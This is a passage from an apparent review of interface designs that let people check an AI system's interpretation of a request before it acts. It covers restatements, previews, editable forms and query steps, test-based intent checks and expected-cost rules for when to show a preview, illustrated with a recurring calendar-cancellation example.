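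The study's small tables could also have hidden some benefits of restatements. They had only 20 to 30 rows, so people could check many results by eye, and several participants expected the steps to be more valuable in larger tables. On the other hand, only three of the 24 participants had little or no programming experience, and the average spreadsheet user may find "select rows where" less natural than this group did. The system failed to produce steps for 13 of the 159 requests in the restatement group, and sessions of about an hour were too short to show whether people would keep reading the steps after weeks of use.

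Some participants said the steps made them trust the results more. One said that the more you use them, "you get less worried". This trust is a benefit as long as people still read the steps, but it could also lead them to stop reading them.

The experiment therefore mainly supports using restatements to work out what went wrong. People could see a result, usually suspected it was wrong, and used the steps to find the cause. The experiment is much weaker evidence that people would catch the same mistakes in a restatement shown before any result, because nobody in the study saw one at that point.

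### Previews of results

A restatement describes the result, but a system can also show a rough version of it, such as the outline and length map in Min and Xia's chat interface. The map has one block for each paragraph of the coming answer. Both displays update if the user changes the prompt.

The user can also interact with the displays directly. Deleting a subtopic from the outline or a block from the map removes that part from the planned answer. Dragging the edge of the map shows the plan in more detail. Selecting part of the outline brings up suggestions, such as adding examples or turning the passage into a list.

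On the shopping site, the list of planned operations lets the user tell a filter from a new search. The two may look alike at first, but a new search might discard a price limit the user already set.

Their design uses a cursor to show a web agent's next click and marks the part of the page the agent is reading. If the agent is looking for basketball tickets and is about to press the wrong button, the user can drag the cursor to the right one. Because the design shows one action at a time, it is better at revealing a wrong click than a wrong plan. The user might see nothing wrong with any single click even if the agent is heading toward tickets for the wrong game.

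Min and Xia suggest comparing such designs on three dimensions: *representation* (whether the preview is an outline, a map, a list or a cursor), *level of detail*, and *manipulability* (how far the user can change the outcome by acting on the preview itself).

The form of a preview determines which misreadings a person can see. Suppose the assistant shows the familiar week view with the five meetings of 9 October greyed out. Someone who meant the 16th would probably notice the mistake faster than if they read the date in a sentence. But the view ends on Sunday, so it cannot show that the assistant will also delete the later meetings in each series, and a calendar has no place for the 14 emails. A designer could show both by adding one line under the week view: "Also deletes all later meetings in these series and emails 14 people."

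A preview needs enough detail for the person to spot a mistake. "5 meetings" is enough for someone who wants the whole day free, but if one of the five is a job interview they had forgotten about, they would need to see the meetings' names to catch it. It also helps if the person can manipulate the preview. If they can only read it, they have to type a new request, which the assistant might misread again, whereas clicking on the greyed-out interview to keep it leaves nothing to interpret. Some designs go further and let the person edit a full plan, then execute the edited version.

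These previews also have drawbacks that Min and Xia's prototypes do not measure. To show an outline before the user sends a prompt, the system must start working on an unfinished request and do so again each time the user pauses, so much of that work is wasted. The user also has to divide their attention between writing the request and watching a preview that changes as they write. Min and Xia's designs are still prototypes, so evidence on previews of results has to come from elsewhere.

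### Previews for an image generator

One study they cite, *GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022), analysed how 138 people steered StyleGAN2, a face-generating model from the previous generation of AI image tools. Each participant saw a starting face and a target face, and moved unlabelled sliders to turn the first into the second. A slider might change the hair, or several features at once.

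Each person did seven tasks with plain sliders and seven with "filmstrip" sliders, using between one and ten sliders at a time. Five small pictures along each filmstrip slider showed what the face would look like at those positions. Moving one slider updated the pictures on all the others.

People using plain sliders began by moving them more or less at random to see what they did, and at first got further from the target. They tended to work down from the top of the screen. With filmstrip previews, people skipped the aimless phase and moved more freely between sliders, apparently choosing the one whose pictures looked most useful. Dang and colleagues estimate that the previews reduced slider movements by 17% and the number of times people overshot the right position by 28%. Both differences grew with the number of sliders.

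But people did not finish significantly faster or get significantly closer to the target, and they found the tasks about as demanding as before. Dang and colleagues think the time people saved moving sliders went into looking at the pictures, which also took a moment to update. A few participants found the pictures distracting. Most participants who stated a preference still liked the filmstrips better.

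This is roughly what one would expect, since a preview saves little when people can reverse a mistake at once. The pictures led people to look instead of using trial and error, but trial and error already took little effort. The same shift could be far more useful in a calendar, where trying out "cancel" to learn what it means could cancel five meetings. The calendar case is an inference, because *GANSlider* did not test actions with lasting consequences.

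### Previews of a chatbot's character

Some instructions govern a long series of actions, so their effects are hard to preview. For example, people who create their own chatbots write a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that shapes everything the chatbot says. A person who tells a chatbot to "be supportive" may get one that never disagrees with them, and may not discover this until well into a conversation.

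*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes an interface from the MIT Media Lab that predicts a chatbot's traits from its system prompt before the first message. It uses the model's *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text.

To measure empathy, for example, they had one AI model write 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job, and five pairs of opposing instructions, one asking for compassion and the other for detachment. They then ran Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the small model behind their chatbots, on every combination of instruction and situation, which gave 400 responses. After discarding responses that did not show the intended trait, they averaged the activations for the compassionate responses and subtracted the average for the detached ones. The result is a *persona vector*, a direction in activation space that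 corresponds to more empathy.

When a user writes a system prompt, the interface calculates

s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

where a is the model's activations at the end of the prompt, b is the persona vector, and ‖b‖ is the length of that vector. The score s measures how far the activations extend in the direction of empathy, and a negative score means detachment. The interface rescales the scores so that users can compare traits, and displays them as a wheel in which stronger traits stick out further. It covers eight pairs of opposites, including honest and sycophantic, funny and serious, and truthful and hallucinatory (prone to making things up).

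Karny and colleagues checked the scores against system prompts that another model had written to express each trait at a level from one to five. The requested level explained between 73% and 90% of the variation in the scores for empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity. It explained 56% or 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 34% for hallucination. This shows that the scores reflect the instructions in a prompt, which a chatbot does not always follow.

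They then recruited 80 people in the United States to create a chatbot that could offer emotional support. After writing a system prompt, everyone rated how strongly they expected the chatbot to show each trait. Forty-two of them then saw the wheel, while the others saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with the chatbot and could revise the prompt as often as they liked.

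Without help, people misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that Karny and colleagues could analyse (they left out toxicity because it never appeared in the scores). Participants expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the interface predicted. Their largest error was greatly underestimating seriousness.

"Misjudged" here means that people disagreed with the interface's own scores. Nobody measured how the chatbots behaved in the conversations, so some of the errors may be the interface's, especially on traits such as hallucination where its scores were weakest. The researchers also had to convert people's ratings to the scale of the scores, which they acknowledge may have made the ratings look more extreme. Still, for every trait, people who expected more of it tended to get higher scores, so they seem to have understood the direction of their prompts' effects better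 than the headline figure suggests.

People who saw the wheel rated its helpfulness at 6 out of 7 on average. But they wrote about as many versions of the prompt as people who didn't see it (1.64 against 1.58), ended up with similar chatbots, and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

They did report more trust in the chatbot, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 5.1. The difference was barely statistically significant, and their trust had not risen significantly more during the session than the other group's, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, it is concerning, because a preview that makes people more trusting without helping them change anything could leave them worse protected than before.

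One participant's comment suggests why the wheel changed so little. This person had explicitly asked for truth and honesty, saw from the wheel that the chatbot was not prioritizing them, and then received false information. The preview had apparently identified a real problem but did not show which words to change. Karny and colleagues suggest highlighting the words in the prompt that most affect each score. With the numbered steps in Liu and colleagues' spreadsheet, users can already correct a mistake in the same text where they find it.

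### Ghost previews and silent acceptance

Previews can also help when the input is not text. *Just Like This* (El Alaoui, Bigham and Rekimoto, 2026) presents a system for building animated 3D scenes with speech, pointing and hand movements. A user can say "put a door on this gate, opening like this" while sweeping a hand through the air. A tracker records the movement, and software fits a circle to the path to estimate where the hinge is and how far and how fast the door opens. A language model then combines these estimates with the user's words and what they pointed at.

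Hand movements can be as ambiguous as sentences. If a person's hand turns through a total of 280 degrees and finishes close to where it started, the person may have shown a door that opens 140 degrees and closes once, or a door that does this twice but opens only 70 degrees each time. In general, a door that opens by an angle ψ and closes again m times produces a total of about 2mψ, so the total alone doesn't determine how far the door opens or how many times.

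The system first draws a ribbon on the screen that traces the path the tracker recorded. It then shows what El Alaoui and colleagues call a *ghost preview*, a translucent door that moves the way the system has inferred from the gesture. If the ribbon is wrong, the tracker missed something and the person should repeat the gesture. If the ribbon is right but the door swings the wrong way, the system has misinterpreted the gesture, and a few words may be enough to correct it. A voice-controlled calendar could separate the same two kinds of error by showing the words it transcribed next to the date it chose.

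The user can approve the ghost, which makes the door solid, or reject it, which removes the door and reopens the request. They can also correct it, for example by asking for a wider opening. If they do none of these and carry on with something else, that "is treated as acceptance," in the paper's words.

That rule makes sense in a scene editor because confirming every door, bird and flag would be tedious, and people in conversation often show agreement by continuing. Mistakes also stay on the screen, where the user can notice and correct them later.

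But people may also move on because they haven't looked at the preview, something interrupted them, or they mean to come back to it. The system cannot distinguish these cases from agreement. For example, the calendar assistant might grey out the meetings on 9 October and wait. The person, already thinking about their day off, might type, "And find me a train to Leeds that morning." Under this rule, the assistant would take the new request as acceptance, delete the meetings and email 14 people.

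It would then look for a train on the 9th as well. El Alaoui and colleagues' system remembers the last six exchanges so that a user can say "make it slower" about something they have just created. This is convenient, but later requests can build on a misreading that nobody examined. Silent acceptance could also mislead designers who judge the system by how often users accept its previews, because every mistake that users overlook will count as a success.

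The experiment in *Just Like This* cannot show how serious these risks are. Twelve people recreated animations using speech alone, speech with pointing, or all forms of input together. They reported finishing 89% of the tasks with all forms of input and 47% with speech alone. All three conditions included ghost previews, so the difference reflects the forms of input, not the previews. El Alaoui and colleagues say that they have yet to test how effective the previews are as a separate component. They do not report how often people accepted a ghost by moving on.

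Allen Cypher's Eager (1991), a forerunner of these previews, used a safer rule: it took over only when the user clicked its icon. Eager monitored people doing repetitive work in HyperCard, an early Apple program for building interactive documents. When it detected a pattern, it highlighted the item it predicted the user would click next. Users carried on working and could see from each highlight whether Eager had understood the task.

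In Eager, moving on committed the person to nothing, because they were still doing the work themselves. A calendar assistant could combine the two rules according to what the person can undo. If the person moves on without answering, it could save a draft of the changes but leave the meetings in place and the emails unsent until they say yes.

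## Inspecting and editing the system's working version of a request

A restatement describes what the system is about to do, but it can leave out part of the query, program or calendar instruction that will run. Some designers therefore show people the working version itself. *Source inspection* means opening the code, query, settings or tool call that will run, and the parts of the input it came from. (A *tool call* is the instruction a model sends to another program.) Other designers put an *editable intermediate representation*, such as a list of steps, between the input and the action. The person can change it, and the system then executes it. The numbered steps in Liu and colleagues' spreadsheet were an early example, since people could change a step and run the result.

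### Reading what will run

For "Cancel my meetings next Friday", the tool call might be:

`cancel_events(date="2026-10-09", mode="for_everyone", series="all_future", notify=true)`

Someone who can read this line learns all four of the assistant's choices from it. It becomes more useful if the system also links each part to the words that produced it:

| Part of the call | Words it came from |
|---|---|
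| `date="2026-10-09"` | "next Friday" |
| `mode="for_everyone"` | "Cancel" |
| `series="all_future"` | None |
| `notify=true` | None |

A designer could highlight the settings that aren't based on any words in the request, so that people check them first. However, a language model doesn't automatically record which words led to which setting. Other software has to infer the links, and it can get them wrong.

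DIY, a 2021 tool for asking questions of a database, let people use such links to make corrections. It showed which table, column or operator corresponded to each word of the question, and offered alternatives in drop-down menus. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, rebuilt DIY to compare it with their own system. With a simulated user who always picked the right alternative, the share of correct queries rose only from 57.6% to 64.7%. One reason is that the simulated user could correct only the parts that the software had linked to a word. In the calendar case, the person would get a menu for the date but not for the series, where they most need one.

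Inspecting the source code mainly helps people who know the language it is written in. Databases usually take queries in SQL, and 14 of the 24 people in Tian and colleagues' experiment said SQL queries were hard to understand and check when a tool gave no plain-language explanation. One participant said they could not tell whether a query was wrong without going back to the data.

Knowing the language may not be enough either. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 people with Python experience five short programs meant to do the same task. One was correct, and the other four contained errors that a language model had produced. The tasks came from a collection meant for entry-level programmers, and participants could run the programs. With only the programs to go on, they gave the right answer 40% of the time. On one task, two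 of the people who failed had started from a guess about which program was right and tested only some of them.

One line of settings is easier to check than five programs, so an expert might be able to check the calendar call. Most people would need a version they can read that still controls what runs.

### A form for the calendar request

The assistant could turn the request into a small form:

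| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Friday 9 October | "next Friday" |
| Meetings | All 5 on that date | "my meetings" |
| Action | Call off for everyone | "Cancel" |
| Recurring meetings | Delete all later occurrences too | Assumed |
| Notices | Email 14 people | Assumed |

The person opens the date field and picks 16 October. The change then reaches the calendar in four stages:

1. Conventional software, with no language model in it, replaces the stored date.
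2. It looks up the 16th, finds five meetings with 11 other people, and updates the entries for meetings and notices.
3. The entry for recurring meetings stays as it was, because nothing about it depends on the date. The person can now see it and change it to "this date only".
4. When the person presses the button, the software reads the entries and sends the calendar one cancellation for each meeting on the 16th.

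The model interprets the request once, when it fills in the form. After that, each edit has a fixed effect, like the Bold button in a word processor. If the person typed a correction instead, the model might change a setting that was already right.

The second stage is easy to get wrong. If the software changed the date but kept the list of meetings it had already found, the form would show "16 October" but the button would still cancel the meetings on the 9th.

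A form like this is possible because a designer can list in advance the details a cancellation involves. Nobody can do that for every database question or program someone might want. Researchers have tried other representations for those cases, but with these the system often has to run a model again before an edit takes effect.

### Query steps in plain language

STEPS, a system by Tian and colleagues, lets people correct a database query by editing sentences. A model first translates the user's question into SQL. Rule-based software then splits the query into clauses and translates each into English, so that `SELECT` becomes "Return" and `ORDER BY` becomes "Sort the records based on". It lists the clauses in the order the database carries them out, which differs from the order programmers write them in. For a question about adult students, the steps might be to take the student records,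 keep those with an age over 18, and return the names.

The user can edit, add or delete steps. If the edit only swaps a name or a value, or changes which columns to return, fixed rules make the same change in the SQL. For anything more complicated, a second model writes a new clause from the edited step, and the rest of the query stays as it was. More rules then fit the clauses together, for example by adding a table that the new clause refers to.

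Editing a step identifies where the mistake is. In an earlier system, NL-EDIT, people wrote a message describing the correction, so the model had to work out which part of the query to change and how. Tian and colleagues point out that this can be as hard as interpreting the original request.

The 24 participants each tried STEPS, the rebuilt DIY, and MISP, which asks yes-or-no questions about which columns belong in the query. They had ten minutes with each tool to attempt eight tasks.

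| Tool | Tasks completed | Tasks completed correctly | Share of completed tasks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | 3.0 | 1.7 | 57% |
| DIY | 5.4 | 3.5 | 68% |
| STEPS | 6.7 | 5.7 | 86% |

People who had never used SQL did about as well as people who wrote it fluently, although only four people were fluent. So the steps seem to have let people correct queries they could not have read. But about one in seven of the queries people finished with STEPS was still wrong, and people felt more confident with STEPS than with the other tools.

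In a simulation with a user who noticed every mistake and described every fix correctly, STEPS got 97.9% of queries right. The simulation and the experiment used different sets of tasks, but the gap between their results suggests that real users overlook some mistakes or phrase some fixes in ways the system misinterprets.

The simulation started from a model that was right only 57.6% of the time. Current models leave fewer mistakes to fix, and those that remain may be harder to spot. The queries also only read data, so a wrong one gave a wrong answer but did no damage.

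### Tests as statements of intent

A test gives the expected result for one input. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the program could return [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of the 2, or [1, 3, 4], which removes both. A person can choose between these results without reading any code. The calendar assistant could similarly ask, "Should the team meeting on 23 October still be in your calendar?" Answering yes would rule out deleting the series.

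TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research that *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced, chooses such tests automatically. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests, and the system runs every program on every test. It then shows the user the test that splits the candidates most evenly. In the 2024 version, a test's score is

s = min(P, F) / max(P, F)

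where P is the number of candidates that pass and F is the number that fail. With five candidates, a test that two pass and three fail scores 2/3. A test that all five pass scores 0, because a "yes" would eliminate nothing.

If the user says that the program should pass the test, TiCoder removes the candidates that fail it. If the user says it should fail, TiCoder removes the candidates that pass. The user can also answer that the result is undefined, in which case TiCoder keeps all the candidates. In a second version, a user who rejects a test can supply the correct result.

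Fakhoury and colleagues had the same 15 people use both versions. When participants judged two proposed tests before seeing the remaining programs, they gave the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 40% without tests. They also rated their mental load lower, at 28 out of 100 instead of 45. When they had to supply the results themselves, they were right 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than without tests.

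This setting favoured TiCoder because the researchers had fixed the candidates in advance and picked tests that would eliminate one or two of the wrong ones. Nine of the 15 participants were academics, although Lahiri later described them all as professional developers.

One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the answer 0 agreed with it, but when the answer was left blank, half the people typed 3. Recognising the right answer was easier than producing it, though Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might not have caught the mistake if the test had proposed 3.

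One wrong answer about a test makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so all the remaining choices are wrong. Someone who overlooks a mistake in a restatement still has the other lines to help them. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that people can skip a test they are unsure about.

Lahiri's article describes later work on several kinds of statement that software can check against a program. Tests require the least effort. A *postcondition* is a rule about the result that the software checks whenever the program runs. A logical specification lets a verifier prove that the program is right for every possible input. With some specialised languages, software can generate a correct program directly from what the person writes. Language models can now draft such statements. Postconditions written by models caught one in eight bugs in a collection of hundreds of real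 bugs from Java projects. Lahiri acknowledges that most of the evidence still comes from benchmark problems.

### Partial translations into logic

nl2spec, a research tool from 2023, translates English requirements into temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. It shows which phrase produced which piece of the formula, and the user can correct, add or delete these pairs before the model translates the whole sentence again. As in STEPS, the user can point to the part that is wrong. But the pieces are still formulas, so the user has to be able to read a little logic.

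Even experts can miss an error in a short formula. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and the result to contain no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because nothing in the specification requires the program to include the shared elements. The first condition was

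x ∈ result ⇒ (x ∈ a and x ∈ b)

and it should have been

x ∈ result ⇔ (x ∈ a and x ∈ b)

The same mistake is easy to make in English. An assistant can follow the calendar rule "Every event the assistant deletes must be one of my meetings on 16 October" without deleting anything.

An automated check found the error. It starts from a test with a known correct result, such as the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, which have 2 and 3 in common. A specification is *sound* on this test if it accepts the correct result. Its *completeness* is the share of altered results that it rejects. The faulty specification accepts 2, 3, so it is sound here. It rejects 2, 5 but accepts 2 alone, so its completeness on these two alterations is one half.

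The check needs correct results to start from, and Lahiri stresses that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right. Tests could therefore help users check a logical formula they cannot read. The user would approve a few examples, and the software would check the formula against them.

### Editable agent plans

An agent can show its plan for a long task as a list of steps. In Cocoa, a research prototype from 2024, the user and the agent edit the plan together in a document, and the user can do a step themselves or hand it to the agent. Magentic-UI, which Microsoft Research released in 2025, lets the user change a web agent's proposed steps before the agent begins.

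An edited plan controls the action less tightly than the calendar form does, because each step is an instruction in ordinary language that the agent has to interpret when carrying it out. If someone changes "Cancel all meetings" to "Cancel the meetings I organise and decline the rest", the agent still has to decide what to do with recurring meetings. A 248-person study of plan editing has tested whether people find the faults in a plan.

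In *IntentLint*, Feng, Zhao and Crisan (2026) cite Cocoa as showing that shared, inspectable plans improve work between people and AI. They object that such systems still treat what the person wants as fixed, even though it changes over time and is often shared by a team.

### Rules that outlast a request

IntentLint keeps a list of editable rules for people who analyse data together in a *computational notebook*, a document that mixes code, results and notes. It checks the analyst's request before an AI assistant writes any code. The name comes from "linters", tools that warn programmers about suspicious code.

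For example, an analyst types "add correlation analysis of all the variables". A model compares this with the rules and the notebook's contents, warns that "all the variables" is ambiguous, and suggests a version of the request that names them. It may also propose a new rule about how the team should specify correlations. Each rule has a name, an author, a description, a condition that triggers it, and a severity of "info", "warn" or "error". The analyst can edit a rule before sharing it.

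The analyst can therefore edit both the current request and the rules that apply to later ones. A revised request goes straight to the coding assistant, while a revised rule affects only future warnings, which the analyst can ignore. In the calendar, someone could save the rule "When I cancel a recurring meeting, I mean only that day's occurrence" instead of correcting the same field every time.

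Sixteen people with data analysis experience used IntentLint for 20 minutes and GitHub Copilot, a common coding assistant, for another 20. They revised their requests more often with IntentLint (75 times, against 40 with Copilot alone) and edited code directly less often (18 times, against 33). They rated IntentLint much higher for detecting problems early, and their workload ratings did not differ significantly. Feng and colleagues did not set out to test whether the analyses were any better. Their survey result on whether requests became clearer is hard to interpret because they report it at two different significance levels.

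The warnings averaged 22 per session, or roughly one a minute. People might tolerate that for 20 minutes but not for a whole working week. Some were false alarms, as when IntentLint warned about a conflict because two unconnected parts of a notebook happened to use the same variable name, or warned about changes to lines that didn't affect anyone else's work. When two people judged 860 cases in which a rule might apply, IntentLint's agreement with them averaged 0.86 but fell to 0.64 for the least reliable rule.

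Participants accepted 86 of the 157 rules that IntentLint proposed. Some of the rejected rules recorded one-time decisions that participants didn't want applied to later work. Similarly, someone who chooses "this date only" for one meeting in a calendar assistant may be stating a general preference or making an exception, so the assistant should probably ask before saving the choice as a rule.

### Inspecting a model of someone's day

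*Graphing the Everyday* (Jayasiriwardene, Mountford and colleagues, 2026) examined what people notice when they see a system's detailed record of what they said. Sixteen people described their day to a voice assistant that looked for times when it could suggest a walk. As they spoke, a language model extracted events, places and free periods into a *knowledge graph*, a network of items and the relations between them. A *state machine*, a set of conversational stages with rules for moving between them, determined what the assistant asked next.

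After the conversation, the researchers showed each participant the state machine, the knowledge graph and a short written summary, and asked them to look for mistakes. Of the 221 statements the researchers coded from these sessions, 20 were about missing information, 20 about events in the wrong order, 16 about wrong times, and 12 about duplicates, such as separate entries for "grocery store" and "supermarket". These counts are of comments, so they don't give an error rate. One participant had said they would start studying at 2 pm, but the graph recorded them as free from 2 to 6.

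The two diagrams revealed different kinds of problem. The graph let people check what the system had recorded. The state machine showed one participant that the instruction behind the assistant's replies matched what they had said more closely than the replies did. The system had apparently understood this participant but responded poorly, which a restatement alone would not have revealed.

Nobody could edit the graph, though some participants asked to, including one who wanted to change it during the conversation. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues nevertheless recommend reserving the graph for developers and researchers, because managing it would be too much work in everyday use. For everyday use they suggest spoken summaries, such as asking whether the person usually walks to the station at about eight.

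That seems right for a walking reminder, but the study did not compare the two. Some of the errors in the study would also be hard to notice in a summary. For example, a person might agree that they go to a grocery store on Mondays and a supermarket on Thursdays without realising that the system has recorded two different places. Participants looked for mistakes because a researcher asked them to, so the study doesn't show that people would inspect either version on their own.

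The calendar form raises the same question of how much detail to show. One group of settings for the whole day is quick to read, but the person cannot use it to "call off the two meetings I run and decline the other three". Giving each of the five meetings its own settings for the action, the series and the notices would make 16 fields, including the date. A reasonable compromise is to show shared settings for all the meetings and let the person open any meeting that needs different ones.

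Ram and colleagues distinguish between an outcome someone wants and the concrete operations that might produce it. More fields would not help if they all describe operations. The person wants 16 October free, but the form lists cancellations. They could check every field and still have a dentist's appointment that day, because the assistant didn't count it as a meeting. A field at the top that reads "Goal: keep the whole day free" would make the remaining appointment easier to notice.

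### Keeping the request and the form in step

After the person changes the date, the form shows 16 October, but the conversation still contains "next Friday". If they then ask for a train that morning, the model may go back to the original words and search on the 9th. The assistant needs to treat the form as the current version of the request and send the form's values to the model with each new message.

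The opposite problem arises if the person edits the date on the form and then types "Leave out the interview". An assistant that rebuilds the form from the conversation could make the new change but also restore the old date. Changing only the affected field and highlighting it is safer. Tian and colleagues rewrote only the clause that the user had edited for a similar reason. Earlier research by some of them had found that regenerating a whole query often introduced new mistakes.

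Where the system stores the edits also matters. Ram and colleagues describe designs in which a person's earlier instructions lose influence as new material accumulates, much as Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent did. Storing the form separately from the conversation would protect the date the person chose from this.

IntentLint largely avoids having two versions of a request by editing the request itself. If the analyst accepts a suggestion, the clearer wording replaces the original. This works well for a sentence or two, but a request that spelled out the settings for five meetings would be harder to read than a form.

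### Edits the system cannot honour

The person in the calendar example also wants to apologise to everyone affected, but the form has no field for this. A designer could add a message box, but if the calendar service sends only a standard notice, the assistant can't deliver the message through it. Accepting the text and then dropping it would be worse than having no box, because the person would think they had apologised. The assistant could instead offer to send separate emails, or say next to the box that the service does not support messages.

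Other edits are possible only for some meetings. A person can cancel a meeting they organise but may only be able to decline someone else's. The form should show which of these they can do before they press the button.

STEPS had a subtler version of the problem. If an edited query contains two sorting clauses, its rules keep only the first, so a sorting step that someone added could be lost. It also misread some edits. One simulated correction asked for categories "where the total cost of therapy exceeds 1000", but the system applied the condition to individual records instead of to each category's total. In the experiment with real users, a common difficulty was that people did not specify which table they meant when several had a column with the same name.

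A system can expose mistakes like these by translating the query back into English after each edit, so the person can see how their correction changed it.

Drop-down menus prevent edits that the system can't carry out, because a menu can list only what the system can do. But 11 of the 24 people in Tian and colleagues' experiment complained that DIY's menus limited the changes they could make. Free text allows any edit, but the system may misinterpret it. A calendar form, for example, could use menus for the date and the series, where there are few options, and free text for the message.

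Sometimes the representation has no way to record something that matters to the person. Several participants in the routine study rejected a suggested walk at a time when they were free, and one explained that it was a matter of energy. Correcting an entry in the schedule wouldn't have helped, because the graph recorded when people were available but not how tired they would be.

### What 198 systems let people inspect

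Ram and colleagues' review gives some idea of how common these designs are in research. They searched eleven human–computer interaction conferences and journals and found 1,352 papers published between January 2016 and August 2026. Two authors screened the titles and abstracts separately and agreed to exclude 977. They read the other 375 in full, excluded 182 more, and added five papers they already knew about, for a total of 198.

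The two authors independently classified 50 of the papers, discussed their differences and classified those papers again. They then divided the rest between them. They classified the assumptions about users built into each design, because they could not learn from a paper what a system's users actually had in mind. They included only systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, and left out systems for operational control, so an assistant that only manages a calendar would not have qualified.

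Ram and colleagues found that systems frequently generate something first and then ask people to react to it. Most of the designs for each kind of gap in a request worked this way, whether the person was indifferent to a detail, had an answer in mind or had not decided. They attribute this partly to how easily current models can produce candidates.

Offering several finished candidates suits people who are undecided, but Ram and colleagues criticise its use for people who have already made up their minds. Someone who knows they mean 16 October would rather pick the date than look through three proposed versions of the day. An editable form serves both groups better, because undecided people can react to what it shows and others can fill in the field they want.

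Their other main finding is that systems rarely represent what the user wants as an object that the user can inspect, revise and reuse. They later qualify this, noting that systems that keep a user's intent beyond a single exchange already commonly let people return to it or refine it. For example, Stylette turns a goal for the look of a web page into a set of properties and values that the user can inspect and apply. Far fewer of these systems let people apply such an object to something else. In a calendar, that might mean saving the corrected form as "Clear a Friday" and dragging it onto another date.

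Few systems record who contributed what, either. CoExploreDS, a design tool, does mark which parts came from the user and which from the AI system. Ram and colleagues cite research suggesting that, without such a record, people can come to believe a system's suggestion was their own idea. The "Basis" column in the calendar form is a simple safeguard against this, as long as the assistant keeps an entry marked "Assumed" until the person chooses it. If the assistant changed the label whenever someone pressed the button without touching the field, the saved form would present the assistant's guess as the person's decision.

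## The case for showing or asking only when the system is unsure

A person who types "Decline the 3 pm budget meeting on 16 October" gains little from a form that repeats the request, but still has to read it or at least find the confirm button. If a system interprets most requests correctly, most previews repeat what people already know, and each one takes some of the attention they need for the few unclear requests. Some designers therefore argue that a system should carry out clear requests, and show its interpretation or ask a question only when the doubt and the possible damage justify interrupting the person.

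### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The view goes back at least to 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* set out twelve principles for software in which either the person or the system can take the next step. Under several of these, the system should estimate how sure it is of the user's goal and weigh the likely benefits and drawbacks before acting. It should ask when the answer would settle something important, while considering how much a needless question would bother the user. It should also make its wrong guesses easy to dismiss.

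Horvitz's example, LookOut, was also a calendar assistant, and it worked inside Microsoft Outlook. Whenever the user opened an email, a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something or see their calendar. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

It chose between them by *expected utility*, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If p is the probability that the user wants help, the expected utility of acting is

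p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

and the formulas for asking and doing nothing have the same shape. Here is an example with invented values on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | User wants help | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With these values, asking is better than doing nothing once p exceeds 1/3, and acting is better than asking once p exceeds 3/4. The system therefore needs only two thresholds. LookOut let users set them directly or enter their own values for the outcomes.

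The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system needs to be surer before it opens one. Horvitz found that people spent longer on long messages before they wanted calendar help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it on those messages. If the user ignored a question, LookOut apologised and withdrew. El Alaoui and colleagues' scene editor instead treats moving on as acceptance.

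An unsure system can also do less. When LookOut could not work out which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week. Similarly, an assistant might know which Friday the user means but not whether to cancel recurring meetings for that day only or the whole series. It could cancel that day's occurrences, which both readings include, and leave the rest of the series alone until it knows more.

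LookOut differs from a current AI assistant in two ways. First, it had to guess whether the user wanted anything, whereas someone who types "Cancel my meetings next Friday" clearly does, and the doubt is about which of the sixteen readings they mean. Second, the most LookOut did was display an appointment that the user could edit and then save, which is a preview. Horvitz's argument supports using probabilities to decide when to interrupt someone, but it is a weaker precedent for skipping the preview before an assistant emails 14 people.

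### An expected-cost rule for previews

The same reasoning leads to the earlier inequality for when a preview is worthwhile. Let p now be the chance that the system's reading is right, C the harm from acting on a wrong one, d the share of misreadings that the person catches in a preview, and v the burden of looking at it.

Without a preview, the expected cost of misreadings is (1 − p) × C. With one, the person always pays v, and only the misreadings they overlook go on to do damage, so the expected cost is v + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × C. The preview is therefore worth showing when

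(1 − p) × d × C > v

Suppose the system is right 95% of the time, a wrong action wastes an hour, people catch 60% of misreadings, and a preview takes 15 seconds to read. The preview saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 60 = 1.8 minutes on average, so it is well worth showing. Now suppose the system is right 99% of the time and people catch only 13.6% of misreadings, a rate from research on whether people check what they are shown. The preview then saves about 5 seconds on average, a third of the time it takes to read.

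Either change alone would have left the preview worth showing. At 99% accuracy, a preview still saves more time than it takes if people catch 60% of misreadings (0.36 minutes saved). At 95% accuracy, it does so even if they catch only 13.6% (0.41 minutes). Leaving out previews therefore makes sense only if the system is very accurate and people barely check them, or if mistakes do little harm.

That last condition matters a great deal. Rearranging the rule gives the accuracy above which a preview stops paying:

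p = 1 − v / (d × C)

If people catch 60% of misreadings and a missed one wastes an hour, the break-even confidence is 99.3%. It falls to 79% if the person can repair the damage in two minutes. These numbers are illustrative. The rule also leaves out the time it takes to correct a misreading once someone has caught it, which makes previews look slightly better than they are.

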